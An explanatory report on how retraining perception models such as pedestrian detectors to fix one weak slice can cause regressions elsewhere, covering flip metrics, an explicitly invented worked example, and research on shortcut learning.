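# Slice-level regressions when perception models are retrained to fix known weaknesses

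## Perception models, slices and the repair cycle

A perception model is a machine-learning model that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into a description of a scene, including any pedestrians or cyclists in it. Automatic braking systems in cars depend on such models. Developers usually look for kinds of scene in which a model does badly, retrain it with those scenes in mind, and replace the old model with the new one. The new model is usually better on average, but it can be worse than the old one in some kind of scene that the retraining wasn't meant to affect. Engineers call such a loss a regression. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the term comes from the software industry, where it means a decline in performance after an update. It is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

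### What the model does and how engineers score it

Classification assigns one label, such as person, dog or hat, to a whole image. In detection, the model has to find every object of interest, draw a rectangle (the bounding box) around it and name its class. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) defines pedestrian detection as this task for people in traffic scenes. The model gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and developers discard the boxes that score below some threshold.

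To score a detector, a program compares its predicted boxes with the correct boxes that people have drawn on test images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual convention of counting a pedestrian as found if the overlap between a predicted box and the true box is at least half the area that the two cover together. Recall is the share of pedestrians present that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses, so a detector that finds 92 of 100 people has a recall of 92% and a miss rate of 8%. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that really contain a pedestrian, so false alarms lower it. Recall tends to get more attention in braking systems, because a miss can kill someone while a false alarm causes a needless stop.

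A recall figure means little without the score threshold and the test images used to measure it. ALFNet, one of the eight detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, missed about 7% of pedestrians when they kept every box and about 61% when they kept only boxes that scored 0.75 or more. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, ran one small off-the-shelf detector on two selections of 200 street images. Recall was 4.5% on a random selection and 12.7% on images picked for their risk, because the risky images contained more pedestrians and the detector reported somebody in more of those images. Comparing two versions of a model therefore requires the same test images and comparable thresholds.

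### Slices, and how an average conceals them

A slice is a subset of inputs that someone can describe, such as pedestrians at night on a wet road. The description is essential because a set containing only the model's mistakes would have an error rate of 100% without showing what to fix. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) defines slices as rules over attributes that safety engineers care about, such as men who are more than 90% hidden by an obstacle. A weak slice must also have unusually high error. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the average loss inside the slice to exceed the average over all the data by more than a chosen margin. Slices may overlap, since a wheelchair user may cross a wet road at night.

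Overall recall is the average of the recall in separate slices, weighted by each slice's share of the test set, so small slices barely affect it. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked whether a widely used image classifier recognised celebrity portraits as pictures of a person. It recognised 94.4% of some 200,000 portraits, but only 31% of the roughly 2,900 portraits of women in hats, probably because it often classified these by the hat instead.

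They found a milder version of the same thing in a real pedestrian detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving footage. Excluding very small pedestrians, the detector missed around 6% overall and about 22% in its worst slice, which held 14% of the pedestrians. These are estimates, because another model labelled the attributes and the team corrected for its mistakes. If they hold, about half of all the misses came from that slice.

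There are signs of the pattern on the road too. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a release from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that pedestrian emergency braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, where most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. A slice that looks sound can also contain a weak one. IIHS had rated a 2023 Honda CR-V "advanced" for night braking, in tests with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. When researchers put reflective strips on a dummy's limbs, the car did not slow at all, with or without street lighting. Night braking has since improved. In tests by the American motoring association AAA, reported in the AASHTO Journal, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. High-visibility clothing still gave erratic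 results in those tests, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Both sets of tests cover whole braking systems, so they do not show how much of the weakness lies in the perception model.

Sometimes the average does not reflect the weak slice at all because the test set has no such cases. In Hüger's pool of 1,000 images, only two counted as night or low light, and the random selection of 200 included neither. For wheelchair users, the problem is missing labels. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, note that well-known driving datasets such as KITTI, nuScenes and Cityscapes label pedestrians without recording who uses a mobility aid, so a team that relies on them cannot compute recall for wheelchair users. Their own dataset of 28,000 images records mobility aids, but they filmed student volunteers in a car park from a four-metre pole, so the images are quite different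 from what a car's camera would capture at a crossing.

### The repair cycle

Repair starts with finding a weak slice. The team runs the model on labelled images kept out of training, because a deep network fits its training images almost perfectly and its few mistakes there reveal little. The team then needs attributes for each pedestrian, which people can write down or a second model can supply. Gannamaneni and colleagues got them from CLIP, which matches images to phrases, and then used a search program to find combinations of attributes with unusually high error. Other methods skip the attributes and cluster the images by their internal representation in a neural network. In the portrait experiment, one such method, DOMINO, returned a top slice that contained 64% of all the misses, which is too broad to use in deciding what to photograph next.

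Once the team has described a weak slice, it can collect and label more images of that kind, or it can reweight the existing images so that an error on a pedestrian from that slice adds more to the training loss. Then it retrains the model, either from scratch or from the existing parameters. Some repairs alter the model directly, without full retraining. The weak slice that the update is meant to fix is called the repaired slice.

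In the rest of this report, the deployed version is the model now in service, and the candidate version is the retrained or repaired model that the team proposes to release. The team tests and compares the two, then either releases the candidate, which becomes the deployed version, or holds it back. After a release, the team starts searching for weak slices again, and a product may repeat this cycle many times over several years.

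A slice regression is a drop in performance on a slice from the deployed version to the candidate version. A negative flip is a single case that the deployed version got right and the candidate version gets wrong. Negative flips are common even in updates that improve overall accuracy. In one ImageNet experiment by Ricci and colleagues, ordinary retraining with additional classes cut the error rate on the original classes from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the test images from those classes went from right to wrong. The error rate still fell because more images went from wrong to right. Negative flips cause a slice regression when they are concentrated in one slice rather than scattered across all kinds of scene.

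A new error can matter more than an old one, even if the total number of errors falls, because other software and people have adjusted to the mistakes a model is known to make but not to its new ones. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* with an imagined accounts department that reads receipts with a text-recognition model and keeps a list of known fake company names, such as "G00gle" with two zeros. An update makes the model more accurate overall but more likely to read zeros as letters. It now reads the fake name as "Google", the list no longer catches it, and the fraud goes through a system that everybody believes has improved.

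### A worked example

The pedestrian detector in this example and all its numbers are invented. Its test set contains 10,000 pedestrians in four slices that do not overlap. The team found that the deployed version did badly at night on wet roads, so they added training images of such scenes and retrained it.

| Slice | Pedestrians | Recall, deployed version | Recall, candidate version | Change in pedestrians found |
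|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight walkers | 7,000 | 95% | 95.5% | +35 |
| Night, dry road | 2,000 | 90% | 91% | +20 |
| Night, wet road (repaired slice) | 600 | 70% | 85% | +90 |
| Wheelchair users | 400 | 85% | 80% | −20 |
| All | 10,000 | 92.1% | 93.35% | +125 |

Recall must be at least 80% at night on a wet road and at least 82% for wheelchair users. The deployed version meets the requirement for wheelchair users but not the one for wet roads at night. The candidate version meets the wet-road requirement but finds only 320 of the 400 wheelchair users, and it would need to find 328 to pass.

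Someone who looked only at the bottom row would release the candidate. Daylight walkers make up 70% of the test set, so their half-point gain raises overall recall by more than the five-point loss among wheelchair users lowers it. Even if the candidate found no wheelchair users and matched the table everywhere else, its overall recall would be 90.15%, less than two points below the deployed version's. The table also gives only a minimum for the number of negative flips among wheelchair users. The candidate missed at least 20 whom the deployed version found, and may have missed more, since it may also have found some whom the deployed version missed.

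### Three outcomes that people confuse

When an update performs worse than expected, engineers may say that the fix failed or that the model regressed, but either phrase can refer to quite different events.

An untouched slice can get worse, as it does for the wheelchair users above. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, deliberately produced this effect in image classifiers. They trained a model on 40% of a dataset, then added the remaining training images for one group and retrained, repeating this for each group. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary retraining raised accuracy by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the most improved class and lowered it by 7.7 in the worst-hit class. Pedestrian detectors are a different kind of model and handle far more varied images, so changes of the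 same size shouldn't be expected there. The experiment does show that adding data for one group can coincide with a loss for another. When that happens, the repair may still have worked, and the team has to weigh detecting 90 more people on wet nights against detecting 20 fewer wheelchair users.

A later release can undo an earlier fix. Suppose the team does release a version with 85% recall on wet roads at night, and a later release aimed at something else lets recall slide back towards 70%. This too is a slice regression, but the team has already repaired this slice once and should still have the images and tests from that time. Recall figures for two versions are not enough to tell an undone fix from harm to a slice that nobody ever worked on. If the team had repaired the wheelchair slice two releases ago, the fall from 85% to 80% would be an undone fix, and the team could learn this only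 from the release history.

An intended fix can also be incomplete without causing a regression. Recall on wet roads at night might rise from 70% to 76% when the requirement is 80%. Or it might reach 85% while the detector still misses people in reflective clothing, which a test with dark-clothed figures would not reveal. In either case, holding back the candidate would leave recall on the slice at its earlier, lower level. The team needs to do more work on the same slice or describe it more specifically.

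Developers of systems that can injure people often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of that evidence consists of test results for one version. Retraining produces a different model even when developers intend no change. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data, changing only the random seed, the second model got wrong on average 5.5% of the cases the first had got right. A safety case for the deployed version therefore does not carry over to the candidate version until somebody has checked which parts of the argument still hold.

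## Measuring what changed between two model versions

Recall shows what share of pedestrians a version found, but not which ones. To find out which detections changed, a team runs both versions on the same labelled test set and groups the pedestrians by which versions found them. The worked example uses these invented counts.

| | Candidate version finds | Candidate version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
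| Deployed version finds | 8,982 | 228 | 9,210 |
| Deployed version misses | 353 | 437 | 790 |
| Total | 9,335 | 665 | 10,000 |

The 228 newly missed pedestrians are called negative flips, and the 353 newly found are called positive flips. Overall recall reflects only the difference between them, a gain of 125. The gain would be the same if 125 people were newly found and none newly missed, or if 700 were newly found and 575 newly missed. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a toy example in which two updates change overall accuracy by the same amount, but one has negative flips in one case out of ten and the other in three out of ten.

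### Four scores from one table

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update should be compatible with what users have learned about the old model. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. Their score, which Srivastava and colleagues call backward trust compatibility (BTC), is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

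BTC = found by both ÷ found by the deployed version = 8,982 ÷ 9,210 = 97.5%

BTC leaves out everyone the candidate version newly finds. It is also a poor guide when the new model is very accurate. As Srivastava and colleagues point out, a nearly perfect model can have a high BTC even if most of its few remaining errors are new ones. They therefore added backward error compatibility (BEC), the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made:

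BEC = missed by both ÷ missed by the candidate version = 437 ÷ 665 = 65.7%

About a third of the candidate's misses, then, are people the deployed version found. However, BEC falls when the candidate corrects old errors. Among the daylight walkers, the candidate misses 120 people whom the deployed version found and 195 whom both versions missed, a BEC of 61.9%. If the candidate found 100 of those 195 without missing anyone else, BEC would drop to 44.2%. BEC also doesn't reflect the number of errors, since a model whose only miss was new would score zero.

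The negative flip rate (NFR) comes from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers. They divide the negative flips by all test cases, including those the old model got wrong:

NFR = newly missed ÷ all pedestrians = 228 ÷ 10,000 = 2.28%

Because the NFR divides by all the examples in a slice, it can make a serious regression look small where the deployed version was already poor. If the deployed version had found only 30 of 600 people and the candidate lost all 30, the NFR would be 5%, while BTC would be zero.

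An accurate new model also tends to have a lower NFR simply because it makes fewer errors of any kind. To compare updates across datasets with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the NFR by the value it would have if the two models' errors were unrelated:

Relative NFR = NFR ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate) = 0.0228 ÷ (0.921 × 0.0665) = 0.37

The candidate misses 2.5% of the pedestrians that the deployed version found and 6.65% of all pedestrians, a ratio of 0.37. Yan and colleagues calculated this ratio, the relative NFR, for pairs of classifiers trained with the same architecture and data. The NFR was 6.44% on ImageNet and 7.77% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but the relative NFR was about 30% and 32%. Most of the gap between the two NFRs came from the higher error rate on iNaturalist.

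Relative NFR does not measure harm. If the candidate version missed only ten pedestrians in the whole test set, and the old version had detected all ten, its relative NFR would be about 1.09, far higher than 0.37, although it would be a much better detector.

All four scores need labels. Churn, an older measure, is the rate at which two models' predictions disagree, so a team could compute it on unlabelled footage, but it does not distinguish corrections from new errors. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates and adds that it cannot be inferred from accuracy. Some losses would not show up in any of these measures on ordinary test images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which the model loses its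 resistance to manipulation of an input after the update.

### How large the negative flip rate can be

Bertran and colleagues, whose work on adding data for one group at a time appeared earlier, also proved an upper limit on the NFR:

NFR ≤ the smaller of (old accuracy, new error rate)

A negative flip is a case that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong, so the negative flip rate cannot exceed either the old model's accuracy or the new model's error rate. This limit holds for any set of test cases, so a team can apply it to each slice separately.

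The lower limit on the NFR is the drop in accuracy, or zero if accuracy did not drop. For the 400 wheelchair users, the two limits put the NFR between 5% and 20%, which means the new model misses between 20 and 80 people whom the old model detected. Only a case-by-case comparison of the two models can narrow that range.

The limit is also a reason to set a minimum recall for each slice. A candidate version that met the 82% requirement for wheelchair users could have an NFR of at most 18% on that slice, however little its errors overlapped with the old version's. This is a loose guarantee, so a team that wants fewer flips has to count them.

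### Why the overall figures hide the wheelchair users

| Slice | Newly missed | Newly found | NFR | BTC | BEC | Relative NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight walkers | 120 | 155 | 1.7% | 98.2% | 61.9% | 0.40 |
| Night, dry road | 60 | 80 | 3.0% | 96.7% | 66.7% | 0.37 |
| Night, wet road (repaired slice) | 12 | 102 | 2.0% | 97.1% | 86.7% | 0.19 |
| Wheelchair users | 36 | 16 | 9.0% | 89.4% | 55.0% | 0.53 |
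| All | 228 | 353 | 2.28% | 97.5% | 65.7% | 0.37 |

The candidate version newly misses 36 wheelchair users, well above the minimum of 20. Their NFR is about four times the overall NFR, but they barely affect overall NFR or recall because they are only 4% of the test set. If the candidate had newly missed only eight of them, an NFR of 2%, the overall NFR would have been 2.00% instead of 2.28%. BTC has the same weakness, since wheelchair users are under 4% of the people the deployed version found. They count for more in BEC because they are 12% of the people the candidate misses. But BEC is only seven points lower for wheelchair users than for daylight walkers, who gained from the update, so a low BEC alone isn't enough to find the right slice.

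Srivastava and colleagues produced an example of this in an experiment that simulated the receipt-reading update described earlier. They trained a character-recognition model on a small clean dataset, then retrained it on five times as much data, in which a quarter of the labels for certain lookalike characters, such as zero and the letter o, were swapped. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77% and BTC was 89%, but accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital letter Z fell from 79% to 21% even though its labels had not been swapped, so checking only the characters with known label problems would have missed this drop.

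Slice figures help only if someone has defined the slice. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues reversed the labels of some training film reviews that contained the word "comedy". When they reversed between 40% and 47% of these labels, the retrained model improved on both positive and negative reviews but got worse on comedies. Tracking accuracy by class would have missed this regression, but it was visible in the negative flips. With 47% of the labels reversed, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, up from 20% with no labels reversed.

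There is good reason to have people look through a pedestrian detector's negative flips as well as count them, because they can notice regressions in groups the test set doesn't label. If the test set in the worked example had no wheelchair labels, no table would show results for wheelchair users. Someone who looked through the 228 newly missed pedestrians would still see 36 wheelchair users. They account for 16% of the flips but only 4% of the pedestrians.

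### Counting flips in object detection

Researchers developed these scores for classifiers, and published flip counts for detectors are still rare. *NEST* (2026), which teaches a detector new object classes in stages, reports average precision (a summary of precision across recall levels) for the old classes and the new ones. These figures can show that a detector has become worse at finding buses, but not which buses it no longer finds.

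*Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (Zhou and Jia, 2026) comes closest to providing a flip metric for person detectors. The study left a detector's network unchanged and compared methods of choosing final boxes from its many candidate boxes. On 319 crowd photographs with 7,246 labelled people, two of the methods found 6,004 and 6,002 people. The first found 154 people that the second missed, and missed 152 that the second found. Replacing the second method with the first would have given an NFR of 2.1% and a BTC of 97.5%. The network was the same in both cases, so a team needs to check for flips after changing the box-selection software as well as after retraining.

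Other work suggests that disagreement between similar detectors can be much higher. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) reports that models of nearly equal quality disagreed on 30% to 50% of samples when assessing human boxes found by the YOLOv3 detector. That figure describes a whole set of models rather than one old and one new version, so it is not an NFR.

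#### Matching boxes and setting thresholds

In detection, unlike classification, whether a prediction is correct depends on matching rules. Zhou and Jia apply the usual minimum overlap of 0.5 and match each labelled person to at most one box, taking boxes in order of confidence. A box that overlaps a person by 0.52 in the deployed version and 0.48 in the candidate therefore produces a negative flip, just as a complete miss would. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) criticizes fixed overlap thresholds in general for discarding information about how severe a disagreement is. In crowds, a box may overlap two people, and the matching procedure then determines which of them counts as found. A simple precaution is to record, for each negative flip, the best overlap that any of the candidate's boxes had with that person, because shifted boxes and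 complete misses need different repairs.

Retraining can also shift a model's scores up or down as a whole, so the old confidence threshold may turn many correct boxes into misses even though the new model ranks them just as well. Zhou and Jia gave each method its own threshold. Using separate images, they chose the one that found the most people while keeping unmatched boxes within a limit shared by all methods. This made the comparison fairer but not exact, since the two methods above produced 1,366 and 1,392 unmatched boxes on the final test images.

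#### False alarms

The two-by-two table omits false alarms because it lists only people who are really there. In the worked example, the four scores would not show whether the candidate version had raised its recall by reporting a pedestrian at every lamp post. A team cannot simply add a row for empty road. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, note that the number of correct non-detections in an image is hard to define, since any patch of background could count as one.

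One study of systems that run several detectors side by side pools missed objects and false boxes into one set of errors for each image, and argues for counting by object. In one example, two detectors are given an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. If any mistake makes the whole image wrong, both detectors fail and the score shows no difference between them. Counted by object, at least one detector is right on two of the three and both are right on one, so exactly one detector is right on a third of the objects. If the detectors were an old and a new version of a model, that share would be the objects whose result changed. A team assessing an update would need to split these changes into losses and gains, and to separate new false alarms from new misses, because the two have very different consequences on the road.

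A box that matches no labeled person is not always a false alarm. Zhou and Jia caution that their count of unmatched boxes depends on the annotations and that nobody checked each box by eye.

#### Flicker across frames

A detector that looks at a car's video one frame at a time can find a pedestrian in one frame, lose them in the next and find them again. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, calls this detector flicker and attributes it to things like partial occlusion, motion blur or a change in lighting that pushes a score below the threshold. A test set of single frames doesn't show whether a miss or a detection lasts. Some of the 36 newly missed wheelchair users might be found a frame later, and some of the 16 newly found ones might be missed.

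Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured flicker by comparing neighbouring frames much as the NFR compares model versions. They counted the objects present in both frames, subtracted those that the detector found in only one, and divided by the number present in both. Averaged over a video, the scores of four detectors common at the time ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%. The obvious flaw in this score is that a detector that never finds anything is perfectly consistent. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025), which uses consistency scores for models that map the occupied space around a car, also warns that changes that reduce accuracy can raise these scores.

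Two newer measures, the average length of unbroken detection and the longest interruption for each target, are easier to connect to braking. *Following the Flow* (2026) reports both for small objects detected with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. The longest interruption matters because a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre between frames at 30 frames a second, and nearly 14 metres in a second. *Albireo* can bridge a gap of up to two frames by predicting where the object has moved. Without such bridging, a single missed frame can make the tracking software drop an object and then wait for several new detections before reporting it again, so the harm from a flip depends partly on software outside the detector. A team could compare the longest interruption for each pedestrian under the two versions, and count a negative flip only when the candidate's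 interruption is longer than the tracker can bridge.

Labelled video is expensive, so some methods do without labels. *Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection* (2026) compares the objects a robot's detector reports where two successive views overlap, counts those without a counterpart, and uses the count to choose which images people should label. The count could also guide labelling after an update, but it would not include a pedestrian whom the candidate model misses in every frame.

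### Weighting flips by severity

A plain count gives a pedestrian on a distant pavement the same weight as one stepping off the kerb ten metres ahead. Nagao and Machida list several detection metrics that distinguish such cases for a single model. One accounts for distance, the possibility of a collision and the time left before it. Another, R3, computes recall separately for each level of risk. Both could be extended to flips, the first by adding up the weights of the newly missed pedestrians and the second by keeping a separate flip table for each risk level.

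The weights given to different misses can decide whether an update counts as an improvement. In the worked example, the update detects 145 more people outside the wheelchair slice and 20 fewer inside it, so it does net good only if missing a wheelchair user counts as less than 7.25 times as bad as missing anyone else. A team might instead weight new misses more heavily than old ones, because other software has adapted to the old ones. The update fixes 353 old misses and introduces 228 new ones, so it breaks even when a new miss counts for about 1.55 old ones. These ratios cannot be derived from test results. Separate tables by risk level partly avoid the problem, because reviewers can see who gains and who loses before anyone chooses weights. Zhou and Jia likewise report matches, unmatched boxes and boxes in ignored regions separately, without weighting them.

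### Should any negative flip block an update?

Forbidding negative flips altogether would block nearly every improvement. Yan and colleagues compared many pairs of ImageNet classifiers and found negative flips in every update, including about 3% when a far more accurate network from 2015 replaced one from 2012. A copy of the old model would have no negative flips, but it would also fix nothing. In the worked example, a no-flip rule would reject the repair on wet roads at night, where the candidate newly finds 102 people and newly misses 12.

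Training a model to avoid flips can also reduce its accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' training method adds a penalty for new mistakes. According to *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a larger penalty should make the new model more compatible but less accurate, because it pushes the model towards the old one's predictions. Srivastava and colleagues accept that giving up some compatibility may be worthwhile when the stakes are low and the affected test cases are rare in actual use. They also note that the task may change, making the old benchmark outdated.

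A limit on the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, need not be zero. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues formulated model updating with the NFR held either to zero or to at most a chosen constant, then relaxed that constraint into a training penalty. Limiting new errors also need not reduce accuracy. When Srivastava and colleagues applied a penalty for new errors to a classifier retrained on partly mislabelled images, both its accuracy and its compatibility with the old model improved, although accuracy on the mislabelled classes often stayed below the overall figure. Other training methods cut the NFR with little loss of accuracy. Rarity is a weak reason to tolerate new errors on pedestrians, since a wheelchair user crossing at night is a rare case in most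 driving data and a miss can be fatal.

A limit on flips for each slice, set above zero, is therefore easier to defend than a ban on flips across the whole test set. It doesn't replace a minimum recall. In the worked example, the candidate version's 80% recall on wheelchair users is enough to fail it. Flip counts add more where recall looks fine. On dry roads at night, recall rises from 90% to 91% even though the candidate misses 60 people whom the old version detected. These misses may be random, or they may mostly involve people in reflective clothing, and the team can find out only by examining them.

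## How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

In the worked example, training on wet roads at night coincided with worse detection of wheelchair users, although the two seem largely unrelated. Retraining may have changed which visual cues the detector uses. Some cues are shortcuts, meaning they predict the label in the training data but not in general. Retraining that weakens the detector's reliance on one shortcut can make it rely more on another, so that people without the second cue become harder to detect.

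### Why training falls back on other cues

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, explain shortcuts with a model that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the model often learns to classify by the background and then mislabels a landbird beside a lake. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the model receives only images and labels, with no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. Training tends to favour whichever cue is easier to learn or less noisy. Large networks can also memorise the few exceptions instead of learning what the birds look like.

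Images usually contain several such cues. Suppose the deployed pedestrian detector uses the outline of a head and shoulders, the contrast between a person and a dark road, and a pair of walking legs. Contrast is a poor cue on a wet road, where reflections are bright. When the team adds wet-road images, using contrast increases the training loss, so training reduces its influence. The loss then rises on images that the detector used to get right through contrast, and training lowers it by relying more on the easiest cue that still works. Nearly all pedestrians in the training set are walking, so the leg cue gains influence. Recall improves for walkers on wet roads and falls for wheelchair users. This explanation is hypothetical, and the recall figures in the example cannot confirm it.

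A cue can also do more harm after a repair without gaining any influence. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simple linear classifier whose cues are independent of each other within each class. If a cue agrees with the label in a share *p* of the training images, its weight is

weight = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts those that point to the wrong one. It is correct if the total is positive. Suppose a classifier sorts cars into city and country types, and the car's shape agrees with the label in 90% of images, the background in 95% and a nearby object in 93%. The weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.59. The table shows the totals for cars whose shape points to the right answer, before and after a repair that makes the classifier ignore the background.

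| Image | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background and object | +7.73 | +4.78 |
| Unusual background only | +1.84 | +4.78 |
| Unusual object only | +2.55 | −0.39 |
| Unusual background and object | −3.33 | −0.39 |

The classifier correctly identifies cars beside an unusual object before the repair but misclassifies them afterwards, although the object's weight stays at 2.59. The background had been offsetting the misleading object, and the repair removed that effect. Alavi proves that in this model the accuracy of the worst group never falls as a repair covers more shortcuts, although the accuracy of other groups can. A repair only has to cover enough shortcuts for the weight of the real cue to exceed the combined weight of those that remain.

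When cues overlap, removing one can raise the weight itself on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives a linear regression example in which removing one of two correlated shortcuts raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. Both mechanisms produce the same slice regression, so the cause cannot be identified from the drop in accuracy alone.

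### A controlled test with two shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the effect after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds and adding a second object beside each car. The model classifies each car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. In training, 95% of city cars had a city background and 95% had a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars had country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

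Li and colleagues set the two cues independently, so 90.25% of the training images had the usual background and object, 4.75% had only an unusual background and 4.75% had only an unusual object. Both were unusual in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 images. The four combinations were equally common in the test images.

They computed a baseline accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each combination by its share of the training data. The background gap is the drop from that baseline on images where only the background is unusual. The object gap is the drop where only the object is unusual, and the combined gap is the drop where both are. They preferred these gaps to worst-group accuracy, which usually reflects only the images where both cues mislead.

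| Training method | Baseline accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group-robust, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group-robust, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group-robust, both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

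Under standard training, the combined gap of 69.2 points corresponds to an accuracy of 28.4%. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the background and the object together influenced the model's predictions more than the car did.

Group-robust training minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss, so it needs a group label for each image. With background labels only, it cut the background gap to 4.2 points but widened the object gap to 26.9, compared with 11.3 under standard training. With object labels only, it almost closed the object gap but widened the background gap to 31.4, compared with 15.4 under standard training. These standard-training gaps differ slightly from those in the table because the team used only the available labels to decide when to stop training. The design of the data explains the trade-off, because 95% of cars with an unusual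 background still had the usual object, so giving those cars more weight did nothing to discourage use of the object.

When the team used only background labels, accuracy on cars where both the background and the object were unusual rose from 29.3% to 39.5%, but accuracy on cars with just an unusual object fell from 86.5% to 69.1%. Someone who tracked only the worst group would have seen only the improvement.

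More drastic repairs widened the background gap more. Discarding training images until every known group was the same size, with object labels only, widened it to 60.2 points. Retraining only the network's last layer on similarly balanced data widened it to 19.1 points. Li and colleagues therefore describe last-layer retraining as more conservative, because it is less likely to strengthen an unlabelled shortcut, though it also does less to remove the labelled one.

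Teams often lack group labels and retrain on the model's own mistakes instead. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. After one pass through the training images, the first model's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After two passes, both figures were around 71%. With the one-pass model, JTT cut the background gap to 8.1 points and widened the object gap to 13.3. Using the two-pass model reversed the effect, cutting the object gap to 5.3 points and widening the background gap to 23.3.

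Even a training change that isn't meant to remove shortcuts can have this effect. CutMix, a common way to improve accuracy, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. It widened the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0 points and narrowed the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8. Li and colleagues think mixing labels by area teaches the model to classify the background when it fills most of the image.

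### Watermarks in ImageNet

Li and colleagues found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. The validation images of cartons have none, and a standard network recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% across all classes. The team then put a faint watermark on every validation image and measured the fall in accuracy over all classes (the watermark gap) and the rise in accuracy on cartons (the carton gap).

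They retrained only the last layer of the network. With ordinary images, the watermark gap was 25.4 points and the carton gap 30. Then they tried three repairs, each with altered training images:

- Texture augmentation repaints photographs in other styles. It improved accuracy on images with unfamiliar textures but raised the carton gap to 36.
- Background augmentation puts objects on other backgrounds. It also raised the carton gap to 36, though it slightly reduced the watermark gap.
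- Watermark augmentation adds random watermarks. It cut the watermark gap to 5.8 and the carton gap to 14, and hardly changed the results for texture and background.

Repainting a photograph preserves the outline of the watermark and sometimes makes it stand out more. Replacing the background leaves the watermark in place because it lies over the carton. In both cases the training images still contained the shortcut.

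These increases are weak evidence. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses the same validation images, reports 50 per class, so a six-point increase in the carton gap amounts to three photographs. The comparison also reversed on a second test set, which had only ten carton images. There, a network trained on repainted photographs had a carton gap of 40 points, compared with 70 for the standard network.

Li and colleagues count any increase in a gap as amplification, however small. Eleven of the repair and training methods they tried on ImageNet widened the background gap, but nine of them did so by only 3% to 9%, or less than half a point. Some increases on UrbanCars are equally doubtful. Its test set has 500 images, about 125 of which have only an unusual background. The figures are averages of six runs, but an increase from 15.3 to 15.8 points is still smaller than the effect of a single image.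 The results for group-robust training are far too large to explain this way.

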